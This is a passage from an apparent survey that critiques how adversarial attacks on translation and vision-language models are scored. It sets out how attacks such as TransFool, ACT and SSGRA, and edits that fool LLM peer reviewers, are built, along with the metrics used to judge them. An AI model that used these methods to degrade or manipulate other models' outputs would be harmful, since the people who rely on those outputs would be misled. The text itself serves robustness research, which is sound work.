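| kNN | German | 39.25% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 19.73% |
| Seq2Sick | German | 37.34% | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 18.70% |
| Relaxed attack | German | 72.55% | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 12.94% |

The paper's summary says that BLEU falls by half while similarity stays above 0.85. Its detailed results show larger decreases, from 0.59 to 0.78 across the two languages and two kinds of model, with similarity between 0.85 and 0.87. The "good" and "bad" reviews would pass at that level of similarity.

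BLEU fell two and a half to three times as much as chrF. Some gap is normal, because a wrong word usually lowers BLEU more than chrF, and there is a gap for kNN too. But the gap is widest for the relaxed attack, which, unlike either baseline, picks the sentence with the lowest BLEU out of 100 samples. If every sample had the same independent chance of halving BLEU, 1.3% would be enough for at least one of the 100 to do so in 72% of cases.

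The transfer results also suggest that much of the attack's success comes from choosing among samples. When the attacker optimized the probabilities on Marian and used mBART50 only to test the samples, 66.27% of the English–French attacks succeeded, compared with 65.16% when optimizing on mBART50 itself. The comparison isn't exact because the transferred attack changed more of the sentence (14.73% of the tokens, compared with 8.92%). For German, the transferred attack succeeded somewhat less often (62.12%, compared with 66.46%).

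An attack's success rate depends on how much BLEU loss counts as success and on the weight $\alpha$, and the same examples can produce very different rates under different thresholds. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* plots the rate for four thresholds and a range of values of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 45$, more than 90% of the altered sentences lost over 30% of their BLEU score, whereas only about 72% lost over half in the main experiment. The success rate also falls as $\alpha$ rises, since a heavier penalty restricts the search more. A related plot covers eleven values of $\alpha$ from 5 to 300, and the lower ones reduced BLEU more but preserved less of the source's meaning.

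One of the paper's German examples shows that an attack can meet the success threshold with a small absolute loss in BLEU. The original English described a "Migration and Integration working group" that wanted to continue its discussions, and the attack changed "group" to "Players". With punctuation marks counted as words and the halving rule for smoothing, the clean translation scores just 0.13 against the reference. It is good German, but its wording differs from the reference, for example in using "Diskussionen" instead of "Beratungen". The adversarial translation leaves "Migration and Integration Working Players" in English and scores 0.04. The absolute loss is less than 0.1, but the relative decrease is 72%, which passes a threshold of 60% but would fail one of 75%.

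The paper describes this altered sentence as fluent and similar to the original. However, "Working Players" is odd English, and a translator might well take the capitalized phrase for a name and leave it untranslated. Seq2Sick's version is much worse, with "discussions" changed to "fossil" and a fragment, "ility", in place of a verb. Yet Seq2Sick's sentences had a lower average perplexity than the relaxed attack's in the English–French test (185 against 229), so perplexity does not seem to be a reliable measure of fluency here.

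The reported decreases can also be hard to reconcile with the success rates. On sentences from books, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with a relative decrease of 0.84. Each of the failures, by definition, lost at most half of its BLEU score. Even if every success had brought BLEU to zero, the average over all sentences could not exceed

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$$

It is unlikely that nearly every attack reached this extreme. The 0.84 figure more likely comes from corpus-level BLEU or from the successful attacks alone. In either case, it would not describe the typical sentence.

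### A translation in another class

*A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) presents ACT (Altering Class of Translation), an attack that tries to move the translation into a different class, for example from a negative review to a positive one, while preserving the source's meaning and class. It targets the class because a reader who wants to know whether a film review is favorable may not care about its exact wording. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* does nearly the opposite, treating every reference translation as its own class.

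ACT is a black-box attack and doesn't optimize its loss by gradient descent. It takes over the word replacements and meaning constraints of two existing attacks on classifiers. One is TextFooler, and the other is BAE, which gets its replacements from a language model trained to fill in blanks. ACT changes only how the search ranks words and when it stops. A classifier $F$ reads the translation and gives each class a logit. Let $z$ be the correct class, $w'_i$ the logit of class $i$ for the adversarial output $y'$, and $y$ the clean output. The search stops when both of these conditions hold:

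$$\text{BLEU}(y, y') < 0.4, \qquad \max_{i \neq z} w'_i - w'_z > 2$$

The second condition requires a clear lead for a wrong class. The first is there because an attacker could also succeed by fooling the classifier with a perfectly good translation. If the translation has changed a great deal, the group reasons, the translation model is more likely to be at fault. To decide which words to replace first, ACT deletes each word in turn and measures how much this lowers

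$$w'_z + 3 \cdot \text{BLEU}(y, y')$$

A word therefore ranks high if the classifier's decision or the wording of the translation depends on it.

A second classifier, which the search never uses, judges whether the class has really changed. On English–French film reviews, 28.12% of the attacks succeeded when the search only had to change the first classifier's label, compared with 40.23% under the two stricter conditions. The stricter conditions did better because an attack that only narrowly changes one classifier's label often doesn't change another's.

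The group tested the attacks on film reviews in two classes (SST-2) and news stories on four topics. The table gives the share of attacks against Marian that changed the translation's class.

| Attack | Reviews, French | Reviews, German | News, French | News, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 8.95% | 12.08% | 2.02% | 2.65% |
| Seq2Sick | 2.14% | 2.71% | not reported | not reported |
| TransFool | 10.21% | 12.35% | 3.30% | 3.43% |
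| ACT with TextFooler | 40.23% | 40.84% | 22.84% | 18.36% |
| ACT with BAE | 38.08% | 31.61% | 7.58% | 7.19% |

ACT predictably does better, since the other attacks weren't trying to change the class. The low rates for kNN and TransFool are more informative because these attacks did change the translations a lot. On another set of film reviews translated by mBART50, the BLEU score between TransFool's clean and adversarial outputs was 43.2, but the class changed in only 12.7% of cases. For kNN the figures were 45.7 and 12.0%. Seq2Sick is a poor example of this pattern because it hardly changed the translations of these reviews, with a BLEU score of 93.7 between its clean and adversarial outputs.

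BLEU also does little to identify the translations that changed class. For TransFool, these translations had an average BLEU of 39.2, only four points below the average for all its outputs. A large fall in BLEU is therefore weak evidence that a reader would get the wrong opinion of the film. Much of the fall must come from rewording, or from errors that don't change the sentiment.

Such errors can still be serious. A wrong date, name or dose doesn't change a text's sentiment or, usually, its topic, so the class test would miss it. With two classes, even complete nonsense has a fair chance of getting the same label as the original text. In one of ACT's examples, the French translation of a favorable review meant "there is nothing else to do, but there is nothing else to do", which the classifier labeled negative. The attack therefore counted as a success, but it would have counted as a failure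 if the original review had been negative.

At its best, ACT finds serious errors that an untargeted attack is not designed to favor. When it replaced "irritating" with "distasteful" in a complaint about a cartoon, the German translation described the cartoon as one of the most tasteful. In another review, ACT changed "the funniest thing in the world" to "the funniest one in the world", and a "startlingly unfunny comedy" became a surprisingly fun one in French.

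BLEU's insensitivity to single words affects ACT too, even though ACT uses a classifier to determine what counts as harm. The original French translation of the second review ended in "étonnamment peu amusante" (surprisingly unfunny). If the attack had only made the model drop "peu", the translation would have called the comedy funny, but BLEU between the two translations would have been 0.89, too high to meet ACT's BLEU condition. The search would have continued until it had changed much more of the translation.

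### When the classifier is wrong

The classifier that judged the French film reviews labels 91% of clean translations correctly, so some of the class changes in the table may be its own mistakes. In one of the group's examples, the original review called a film "unflinchingly bleak and desperate". Ordinary TextFooler changed this to "melancholy and upsetting", and the French translation was correct and just as gloomy, but the classifier labeled it positive. ACT changed the phrase to "bleak and upsetting", which the translation model wrongly rendered in French as "light and moving, endless".

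To find out how common such cases are, Sadrizadeh and colleagues showed 80 French translations from successful ACT attacks to volunteers fluent in French. Three volunteers labeled the sentiment of each translation, and the researchers used the majority label. The paper reports 71.3% agreement but is inconsistent about what these labels were compared with. In one sentence, the comparison is with the dataset's labels, which give the sentiment of the original review. That would mean most of the translations kept their sentiment and most of the attacks failed. The paper's conclusion treats the figure as agreement with the classifier, which fits the rest of the passage better. The classifier would still be wrong about 23 of the 80 translations.

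Another problem is that ACT's word replacements, which are supposed to preserve meaning, can change the sentiment of the English text. For film reviews translated into French, the average USE similarity was 0.84 to 0.85, but an English sentiment classifier gave only 72% of the altered reviews the same label as the originals. In one example, "a solidly entertaining little film" became "a solidly goofy little film", which partly justifies a less favorable translation, though not the French "complètement dégueulasse" (roughly "completely disgusting"). Requiring the English label to stay the same lowered the attack's success rate from 40.23% to 33.92%.

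If the volunteers' 71.3% also held for these remaining attacks, about 24% of all attempts would have turned a review into its opposite for a French reader. This estimate is rough because the 80 translations came from the version without the English check. TransFool's 10.21% would need a similar correction, but the volunteers saw only ACT's translations.

ACT's success rate also depends on the classifier. It fell to 31.78% when a ready-made French sentiment classifier with 84% accuracy replaced the group's own, which had 89% accuracy. It rose to 46.03% when two classifiers guided the search together.

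## Similarity metrics built on neural networks and how they fail on attacked text

ACT's success rates depended on a classifier that sometimes mislabeled good translations. Neural similarity metrics also make mistakes, although researchers developed them to fix BLEU's best-known fault, its failure to recognize paraphrases. The most widely used are BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET.

### How the three metrics work

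BERTScore compares two texts token by token. A language model such as BERT turns each token into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence, and BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. Let $c_1, \dots, c_m$ be the candidate's vectors and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ the reference's, all scaled to length 1 so that a dot product is a cosine similarity:

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j\, c_i \cdot r_j, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i\, c_i \cdot r_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

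BERTScore matches tokens greedily, pairing each token with its best match even if that match is already paired with another token. It therefore has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping. If a candidate repeats "the" five times, all five can match a single "the" in the reference.

Suppose someone replaces "helps" with "assists" in the police sentence. If the two words have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the other eight words match perfectly, BERTScore is $(8 + 0.9)/9 \approx 0.99$, while BLEU is 0.75. In practice the other eight vectors also shift a little, because each depends on its context. BERTScore can detect changes in word order only through these shifts. Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, give the example of "Jane loves Joe" and "Joe loves Jane". Every word also appears in the other sentence, so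 only differences in context can lower the score.

BLEURT and COMET are learned metrics, built by further training language models on human ratings of translations. BLEURT takes a translation and its reference and outputs a single number. COMET also takes the source sentence. A common version, COMET-22, combines embeddings of all three texts and was trained mostly on ratings collected at translation competitions between 2017 and 2019. A related metric, CometKiwi, doesn't need a reference.

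BERTScore and BLEURT can compare an altered input with the original, since each takes two texts in the same language. However, BLEURT was trained on human ratings of translations, not of sentences in which an attack had replaced a word. COMET is unsuitable for comparing inputs because it expects a source in another language. When it scores adversarial outputs, it takes the source and a reference along with the output, and an altered source may contradict a reference written for the original.

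### BLEU's rank in recent evaluations

The annual WMT conference on machine translation tests how well metrics agree with human raters. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report results for 48 metrics, including language models used as judges, but not BLEURT. The table shows scores for some of these metrics, averaged over 14 language pairs. The first score column shows how well each metric agrees with people about which of two translation systems is better, and the second shows how well it agrees with them about which of two translations of the same text is better.

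| Metric | Comparing systems | Comparing translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.669 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.662 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | 0.657 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.624 |
| Control that reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 | 0.533 |

BLEU finished just behind BERTScore and ahead of COMET-22. This was unexpected, because learned metrics had done better in recent years. Lavie and colleagues note that the 2025 texts were longer, deliberately difficult and translated into a wider range of languages, but don't consider the result fully explained. The choice of texts for human rating may also have favored metrics that count shared words or characters, because raters saw only the half that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF.

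The differences in the second column are small. A control metric that uses only the source gives every translation of a text the same score, so it agrees with the raters only when they rate two translations equally. It scored 0.193, so picking a winner at random would score about 0.40. The control that uses only the translation, with nothing to compare it with, scored just 0.05 less than BLEU.

In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), the learned metrics COMET and MetricX agreed best with human raters, while BLEU was close to random for Spanish to Esperanto and moderately good in the other direction. WMT (2026) made assessing translations in context a main focus of its next evaluation. The conference program on Machine Translate lists the findings under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

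Scores from different languages remain hard to compare. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on artificial translations of controlled quality and found that translations of equal quality scored differently depending on the language. Merkhofer and colleagues had corrected chrF for a similar problem before evaluating attacks on Chinese and German systems.

A metric's rank at WMT is weak evidence of how well it handles attacked text, because WMT tests metrics on ordinary translation system outputs rather than on sentences in which an adversarial search has changed a few words.

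### Disagreement about the same attacks

Sadrizadeh and colleagues used the sentence encoder USE, BERTScore and the BLEURT-20 version of BLEURT to measure how well three attacks preserved their inputs, which were all English sentences.

| Attacked model | Attack | Tokens changed | USE | BERTScore | BLEURT-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian, French | TransFool | 13.9% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| | Nearest neighbor | 19.2% | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
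| | Seq2Sick | 14.0% | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| mBART50, French | TransFool | 10.6% | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| | Nearest neighbor | 21.0% | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| | Seq2Sick | 13.6% | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| mBART50, German | TransFool | 11.1% | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| | Nearest neighbor | 21.2% | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| | Seq2Sick | 18.2% | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.58 |

For Marian, TransFool scores highest on all three similarity metrics, but its lead over Seq2Sick is 0.10 on USE and only 0.01 on BERTScore. For mBART50, the nearest-neighbor attack scores highest on USE, while TransFool scores highest on BERTScore and BLEURT. In the French test, the nearest-neighbor attack has the lowest BERTScore.

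A likely reason is that BERTScore averages over tokens. Unchanged tokens match almost perfectly, so the average depends heavily on how many tokens changed, much as BLEU does when an attack replaces words one for one. In the French test on mBART50, attacks that changed fewer tokens always had higher BERTScores. In the German test, however, Seq2Sick changed fewer tokens than the nearest-neighbor attack but scored slightly lower. The pattern also appears in a black-box test on mBART50, again into German, where Zhang and colleagues' WSLS changed 29% of the tokens and TransFool changed 17%. WSLS scored higher on USE (0.86 against 0.84) but lower on BERTScore (0.94 against 0.96).

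Sadrizadeh and colleagues take the BERTScore and BLEURT results as confirmation that TransFool preserves meaning better, since both metrics correlate well with human judgment. Their human ratings can't settle the disagreement among the metrics, because they cover only the French attacks on Marian, where all three metrics already favored TransFool.

The averages also include failed attacks, which often change less. When the group counted only attacks that halved BLEU on the French Marian model, the USE score fell from 0.75 to 0.56 for Seq2Sick and from 0.85 to 0.83 for TransFool. Since 73% of Seq2Sick's attempts failed by this test, its average BERTScore of 0.94 comes mostly from sentences that did little damage to the translation. The paper gives no BERTScore for the successful attacks alone.

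### A narrow range of scores

Unrelated texts can have a BERTScore of 0.85, so a score of 0.94 is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited research papers to get better marks from language models acting as peer reviewers. One attack, StyleAdv, rewrote sentences in the style of the Bible. Its modification rate, the number of changed characters divided by the average length of the old and new sentences, was 131%. The BERTScore between the old and new sentences was still 0.8558, which Lin and colleagues interpret as reasonable agreement in meaning.

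The baseline comes from another part of the same study, which compared human reviews with each other. Pairs of reviews of different papers had an average BERTScore of 0.8468, slightly higher than the 0.8403 for pairs about the same paper. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, separated the two groups clearly, with 0.41 for the same paper and 0.22 for different ones.

If 0.8468 is the score of unrelated texts, StyleAdv's result is only a small step above it:

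$$\frac{0.8558 - 0.8468}{1 - 0.8468} \approx 0.06$$

The rewritten sentences scored about 6% of the way from unrelated texts to identical ones. This estimate is rough, because a long review gives each token more possible matches than a single sentence does, so unrelated sentences may score lower than unrelated reviews. Even so, the score alone isn't enough to show that the rewriting preserved the meaning.

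Leiter and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which other researchers distrusted BERTScore because 0.74 seemed far too high a score for a nonsensical output. Leiter and colleagues point out that a metric's range is arbitrary and that BERTScore's is particularly narrow, so 0.74 may well be a bad score. Reporting the score of random pairs from the same data would help readers avoid both mistakes.

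The narrow range also makes small differences between attacks hard to interpret. In the peer-review study, PuncAttack inserted punctuation marks into words and changed only 0.7% of the characters in the affected sentences, yet it had a lower BERTScore (0.975) than BERT-Attack (0.983), which replaced whole words and changed 14% of the characters. In the published examples, PuncAttack turned "conjunction" into "c&onjunction", and BERT-Attack turned "implicit relation discovery" into "explicit relation discovery". A reader can ignore the stray symbol, but the new adjective reverses the claim. PuncAttack probably scored lower because the symbol splits the word into fragments that have no close match in the original sentence, whereas "explicit" is a normal word in a context where "implicit" would also fit.

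### The antonym objection

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, object to BERTScore as a check on attacked text because an attacker could replace an adjective with its antonym and still pass. They compared "The project was a complete success, exceeding all expectations" with a version in which the project was "a complete failure, falling short of all expectations". The pair had a BERTScore of 0.9644 and a USE cosine similarity of 0.8191. Their own attacks produced texts with average BERTScores between 0.80 and 0.89, all lower than the score for this pair with opposite meanings.

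The way BERTScore is computed supports the objection and suggests that it applies to more than antonyms. Suppose an attacker replaces one token in a sentence of $n$ tokens, the new token and the old one each have a similarity of $s$ to their best match, and the others still match perfectly. Then

$$\text{BERTScore} = \frac{(n-1) + s}{n} = 1 - \frac{1-s}{n}$$

In the nine-word police sentence, replacing "helps" with "arrests" gives a score of 0.97 if $s$ is 0.7. If $s$ is zero, meaning the new word is unrelated to every word in the original, the score is still 0.89. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore accept any replacement for "helps" with a similarity of at least zero. In a sentence of 20 tokens, even a threshold of 0.95 would accept them all. Actual scores would be somewhat lower because a new word also changes the vectors around it, but the threshold still limits how many words an attack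 can replace more than how much it can change their meaning.

Antonyms also tend to have a large $s$ because they occur in similar contexts. Herel and colleagues showed that USE can score "bad" as high as a harmless substitute for "good". Sultana and colleagues don't make this comparison for BERTScore. To show that BERTScore rates an antonym as high as a harmless substitute, or higher, they would also need the score for a phrase such as "a complete triumph".

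BLEU gives their success-and-failure pair 0.40 if punctuation marks count as words. This looks more appropriate, but BLEU would give the same score to a harmless rewording that replaced the same words with others that don't match. Neither metric can test meaning here. The problem also occurs in real attacks. In one sentence, TransFool changed an "outdated system" for funding roads to a "clearer system", and the German translation correctly reproduced the change.

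The other half of the argument, that BERTScore scores acceptable rewrites too low, is less convincing. Sultana and colleagues give the example of a spam message about an "important customer service announcement" that became a notice about changes to the recipient's billing. The rewrite had a BERTScore of 0.8285 and a USE cosine of 0.2871. They consider it good enough because it still serves the spammer's purpose, but it makes different claims, so a low similarity score is reasonable.

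They used a language model to judge similarity instead. GPT-4o gave the success-and-failure pair 1 out of 10. But with Llama-3-70B as the judge, many accepted rewrites contained only fragments of the original message, so how well this solution works depends on the model.

### Attacks on the metrics themselves

In *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, Huang and Baldwin (2023) attacked BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET directly. They looked for small edits to a translation that would lower its score more than the edits warranted. They used 19,000 German-to-English translations from the WMT competitions of 2012, 2017 and 2022, and standardized each metric's scores so that a drop of 1 is one standard deviation across these translations.

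The edits came from four existing attacks. CLARE uses a language model to replace, insert or merge words, Faster Genetic replaces words, Input Reduction deletes words, and DeepWordBug changes characters. An edit qualified if it lowered the metric by more than 1 and raised perplexity by no more than 10. The table shows the share of translations for which each attack found such an edit, as a range over the three years.

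| Attack | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 99% | 99–100% | 20–21% |
| Faster Genetic | 71–76% | 75–80% | 12% |
| Input Reduction | 38–44% | 31–34% | 50–53% |
| DeepWordBug | 7–11% | 7–12% | 10–18% |

COMET was much harder to attack by replacing words, possibly because it also uses the source text, but easier to attack by deleting them. An edit that ruins a translation should lower its score, so these percentages are not error rates. Huang and Baldwin didn't require the edits to preserve meaning, because any automatic check would be a similarity metric too and could be wrong in the same way. Instead, they collected human ratings of how well translations conveyed the reference's meaning, 2,800 for the originals and 2,800 for the edited versions.

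Huang and Baldwin tested 36 combinations of metric, attack and year. In 25, the metric's score fell significantly more than the human ratings did. When "pot" was changed to "casserole" in "I don't have an oven, just a large pot", the COMET score fell by 2.44 standard deviations and the human rating by 0.95. On the 2022 translations, which were generally better, the CLARE and Faster Genetic attacks lowered BLEURT's correlation with human ratings by more than 0.2 and COMET's by more than 0.4. Huang and Baldwin suggest that metrics trained on older, weaker translations have trouble with small flaws in good ones.

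Part of the gap between metric scores and human ratings comes from the experiment's design. The search kept only edits that lowered a metric's score by more than one standard deviation, so the sample favors cases where the score fell too far. Noise in the human ratings also increases their standard deviation, which makes a real loss of quality look smaller on the standardized scale. The experiment shows that a search can easily find translations that the metrics penalize too heavily, but not how often such translations occur without a search.

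An untargeted attack succeeds when the output's score falls, so a metric that penalizes a small flaw too heavily makes the attack look more harmful than it is.

Leiter and colleagues had also tried to find the limits of neural metrics with standard attacks. They concluded that the attacks were unsuitable because the edits changed the text's meaning, so a lower score may be correct.

Huang and Baldwin also tested BERTScore without human ratings. If BERTScore rates an edited translation as almost identical to the original, it should give the two about the same score against the reference. They looked for edits that lowered the similarity to the original by less than 0.3 standard deviations but lowered the score against the reference by more than 0.4. Adding "good" to a sentence about "Latin American ingredients" in music lowered the first by 0.27 and the second by 0.40. Such contradictions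 were rare, occurring for 3% to 6% of the translations with CLARE and none with DeepWordBug. The two limits are also close together, so the contradiction can be mild. Still, an attack paper that uses BERTScore to compare outputs with both the original translation and the reference could reach different conclusions from the two comparisons.

### Optimizing for a higher score

Developers of translation systems can also exploit learned metrics by generating many translations of a sentence and using a metric to choose which one to output. The choice may reflect the metric's biases as well as the quality of the translation. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking may favor systems that do this, and say that human evaluation will replace the ranking.

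When Lavie and colleagues excluded translation systems that optimize for metrics, COMET-22's agreement with people about which system is better rose from 0.709 to 0.770, and MetricX-25's rose from 0.711 to 0.756. BLEU's hardly changed (0.770 to 0.769), which left it level with COMET-22. Much of COMET-22's poor showing in 2025 therefore seems to come from systems optimized for it or for similar metrics.

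Nobody in this competition was trying to break COMET, and the systems still had to produce usable translations. An attack has fewer restrictions, and Zogaj and colleagues' rewriting model eventually degenerated into repetition. In both cases, the metric became less reliable once it had guided the search, so a fair test needs a different metric or human ratings. A second learned metric may be a poor safeguard if it shares the first one's training data and weaknesses. CometKiwi, for example, was trained on the same ratings as COMET-22.

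### BLEU's transparency and its blindness to paraphrase

Newer metrics agreed better with human judgments than BLEU did, but BLEU remained dominant. Leiter and colleagues suggest that this is because reviewers don't insist on anything better, BLEU scores are easy to compare with old results, neural metrics take a lot of computation to run at scale, and researchers don't trust scores they can't explain.

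The last reason is somewhat persuasive when the text comes from an attack. Anyone can trace a BLEU score to the matching word sequences and see that "arrests" scored 0.75 because eight other words stayed the same. BERTScore's arithmetic is almost as simple, but it uses similarities from a language model, which have no comparable explanation. A COMET score comes directly out of a network. If it drops by two standard deviations after one word changes, readers can't tell from the number alone whether the translation got worse or the metric failed.

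BLEU is also easier to reproduce if authors report their settings, which they can do with Post's sacreBLEU signature. BERTScore changes with the underlying language model and COMET with the version, so readers can't repeat a measurement reported only as "BERTScore" or "COMET". Lavie and colleagues solve most of this problem for COMET-22 by giving the exact model and software version.

BLEU's failure to recognize paraphrases matters more when comparing outputs than inputs. Most word-level attacks replace only a few words, so the attacked input is rarely a full paraphrase of the original. BLEU can't distinguish a synonym from an antonym in these replacements, but BERTScore can't do so reliably either, and its narrow range makes the change look smaller. When comparing outputs, BLEU counts an equally good translation in different words as damage. A metric that recognizes paraphrases may avoid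 this error, as in Peters and Martins' comparison of Tower and OPUS.

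## Measuring changed answers from vision-language and large language models

Two good answers to "What is shown in the image?" may share very few words, unlike two good translations of a sentence, which usually share many, because one answer can describe the people in a photo and the other the weather. Reference answers are also scarce. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are no agreed correct summaries of radiology reports for patients. Researchers who attack vision-language and large language models therefore often score the adversarial output against the clean output.

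Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so the same question can get a different answer every time. This complicates the comparison, a problem that hardly arose with older translation systems.

### The score between two clean runs

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives two answers a model might write to the same medical question: "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". The answers mean the same thing, but BLEU with the halving rule gives the pair only 0.40.

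Suppose an attacker adds a typo to the question and gets the second answer. The output comparison is 0.40, so the attack seems to have changed more than half of the answer. But the model could have written that answer without the typo. The score needs a baseline, which is the score between two clean runs of the same model. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two clean outputs, $y'$ is the adversarial output and $s$ is the similarity score, the attack's effect is

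$$s(y_1, y_2) - s(y_1, y')$$

averaged over many runs. Here it is $0.40 - 0.40 = 0$.

Adding a baseline doesn't make BLEU measure meaning. If the attack had produced "Targeted hormone therapy is suggested", BLEU would be 0.43, slightly above the baseline, even though the patient would get a different treatment.

Real baselines can be well below 1 even at temperature 0, which should make a model choose the most likely token every time. *TRIM* (2024) reports that a model answered 20 knowledge questions ten times each at this setting. Compared with the first answers, the later ones averaged 0.77 in BLEU, while the cosine similarity of their embeddings was 1.00. If an attack on this model left a BLEU score of 0.70 between clean and adversarial answers, it would have lowered the score by 0.07, rather than the 0.30 implied by a baseline of 1.

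Generated code also varies between runs. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), GPT-3.5 wrote software tests five times with the same settings. Every pair of runs scored above 85.3% on CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU for code, but no pair reached 100%.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, found that accuracy on the same task could vary by up to 15% between runs with supposedly deterministic settings. They suspect this happens because servers process several users' requests together. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this kind of variation hardly affects probabilities near 0 or 1 but considerably affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. Short answers are also more stable because they offer fewer chances for a different token, so a baseline from one-word answers is a poor guide to how much long descriptions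 vary.

Rauba and colleagues turn the baseline into a statistical test. They draw $k$ answers to the original question and $k$ to the altered one, then compute the embedding similarity of every pair of clean answers and of every clean answer with every altered one. If the attack has no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike. To see how large a difference could arise by chance, they repeatedly shuffle all $2k$ answers into two new groups and count how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one.

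Two runs per group are too few for this test, but five are enough. With $k = 2$ there are only six ways to choose the first group, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six. With $k = 5$ there are 252 ways, which lowers that chance to one in 252. The test can show that the answers changed, but not whether they got worse.

### An attack on images, scored by words

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, attacked three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They changed only the image and always asked "What is shown in the image?" Each pixel value could change by at most $c$, a limit between 0.002 and 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.005 is slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

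The attack, SSGRA, is white-box and uses a weakness in the models' layers. A layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix, which stretches some directions and almost erases others. For example, a layer that turns $(a, b)$ into $(2a,\ 0.001b)$ loses nearly everything stored in $b$. SSGRA alters the image so that more of the model's internal information lies in these nearly erased directions. In outline, it looks for the altered image $x'$ that maximizes

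$$-\lambda \sum_k \cos\big(h_k(x),\, h_k(x')\big) + (1-\lambda)\sum_m \Psi_m(x')$$

The first sum compares the model's internal vectors $h_k$ for the original and altered images. The second adds up $\Psi_m$, the share of the vectors' squared length that lies in directions layer $m$ shrinks almost to zero. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two sums, and tuning set it to zero for Qwen2.5-VL, which left only the second.

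Because the loss contains neither a reference nor a text similarity score, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues measured the attack's effect separately. They compared clean and adversarial answers using BERTScore, which should recognize paraphrases, and ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording stays the same.

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this sequence has $\ell$ words, the adversarial answer $a$ words and the clean answer $b$ words, then

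$$P = \frac{\ell}{a}, \qquad R = \frac{\ell}{b}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the police sentence, replacing "helps" with "arrests" leaves eight of nine words in order, so ROUGE-L is 0.89. Unlike BLEU, ROUGE-L would be the same wherever the replaced word stood. It reflects meaning no better than BLEU does. The two answers about radiation therapy score 0.60, and the one about hormone therapy scores 0.80.

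The table compares SSGRA with the best of six older attacks, chosen separately for each metric. Every score is an average over 100 images, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Model | Pixel limit | BERTScore, SSGRA | BERTScore, best older | ROUGE-L, SSGRA | ROUGE-L, best older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0045 | 0.687 | 0.856 | 0.010 | 0.226 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.816 | 0.875 | 0.236 | 0.291 |
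| Gemma 3 | 0.002 | 0.903 | 0.886 | 0.407 | 0.289 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.0045 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.241 | 0.238 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.005 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.228 |

SSGRA is clearly the strongest attack on Qwen2.5-VL. The paper reports its largest ROUGE-L advantage on this model as 97.93%, but the underlying scores (0.028 against 0.232) give 87.93%. The largest advantage is 95.57%, in the first row of the table.

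The paper's results on Gemma 3 contradict its description of SSGRA as consistently the strongest attack. At the smallest pixel limit, an older attack that makes the model's usual answer improbable did much better. At the two larger limits in the table, 0.0045 and 0.005, the strongest attack by BERTScore is not the strongest by ROUGE-L, and the order under each metric reverses from one limit to the other. The differences at these two limits are too small to matter, because with 100 images and the reported spread, the averages are uncertain by about 0.003 for BERTScore and 0.01 for ROUGE-L.

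The two metrics also differ on Qwen2.5-VL, where ROUGE-L is almost zero but BERTScore averages 0.687. Even that is very low given BERTScore's narrow range. Oddly, the average BERTScore falls from 0.754 at a limit of 0.004 to 0.687 at 0.0045, then rises to 0.724 at 0.005, while the standard deviation rises from 0.04 to 0.21 and then falls to 0.12. About eight scores of zero among answers that otherwise averaged 0.75 would explain the 0.687 average. BERTScore's software gives an empty text a score of zero, so the model probably wrote nothing for those eight images.

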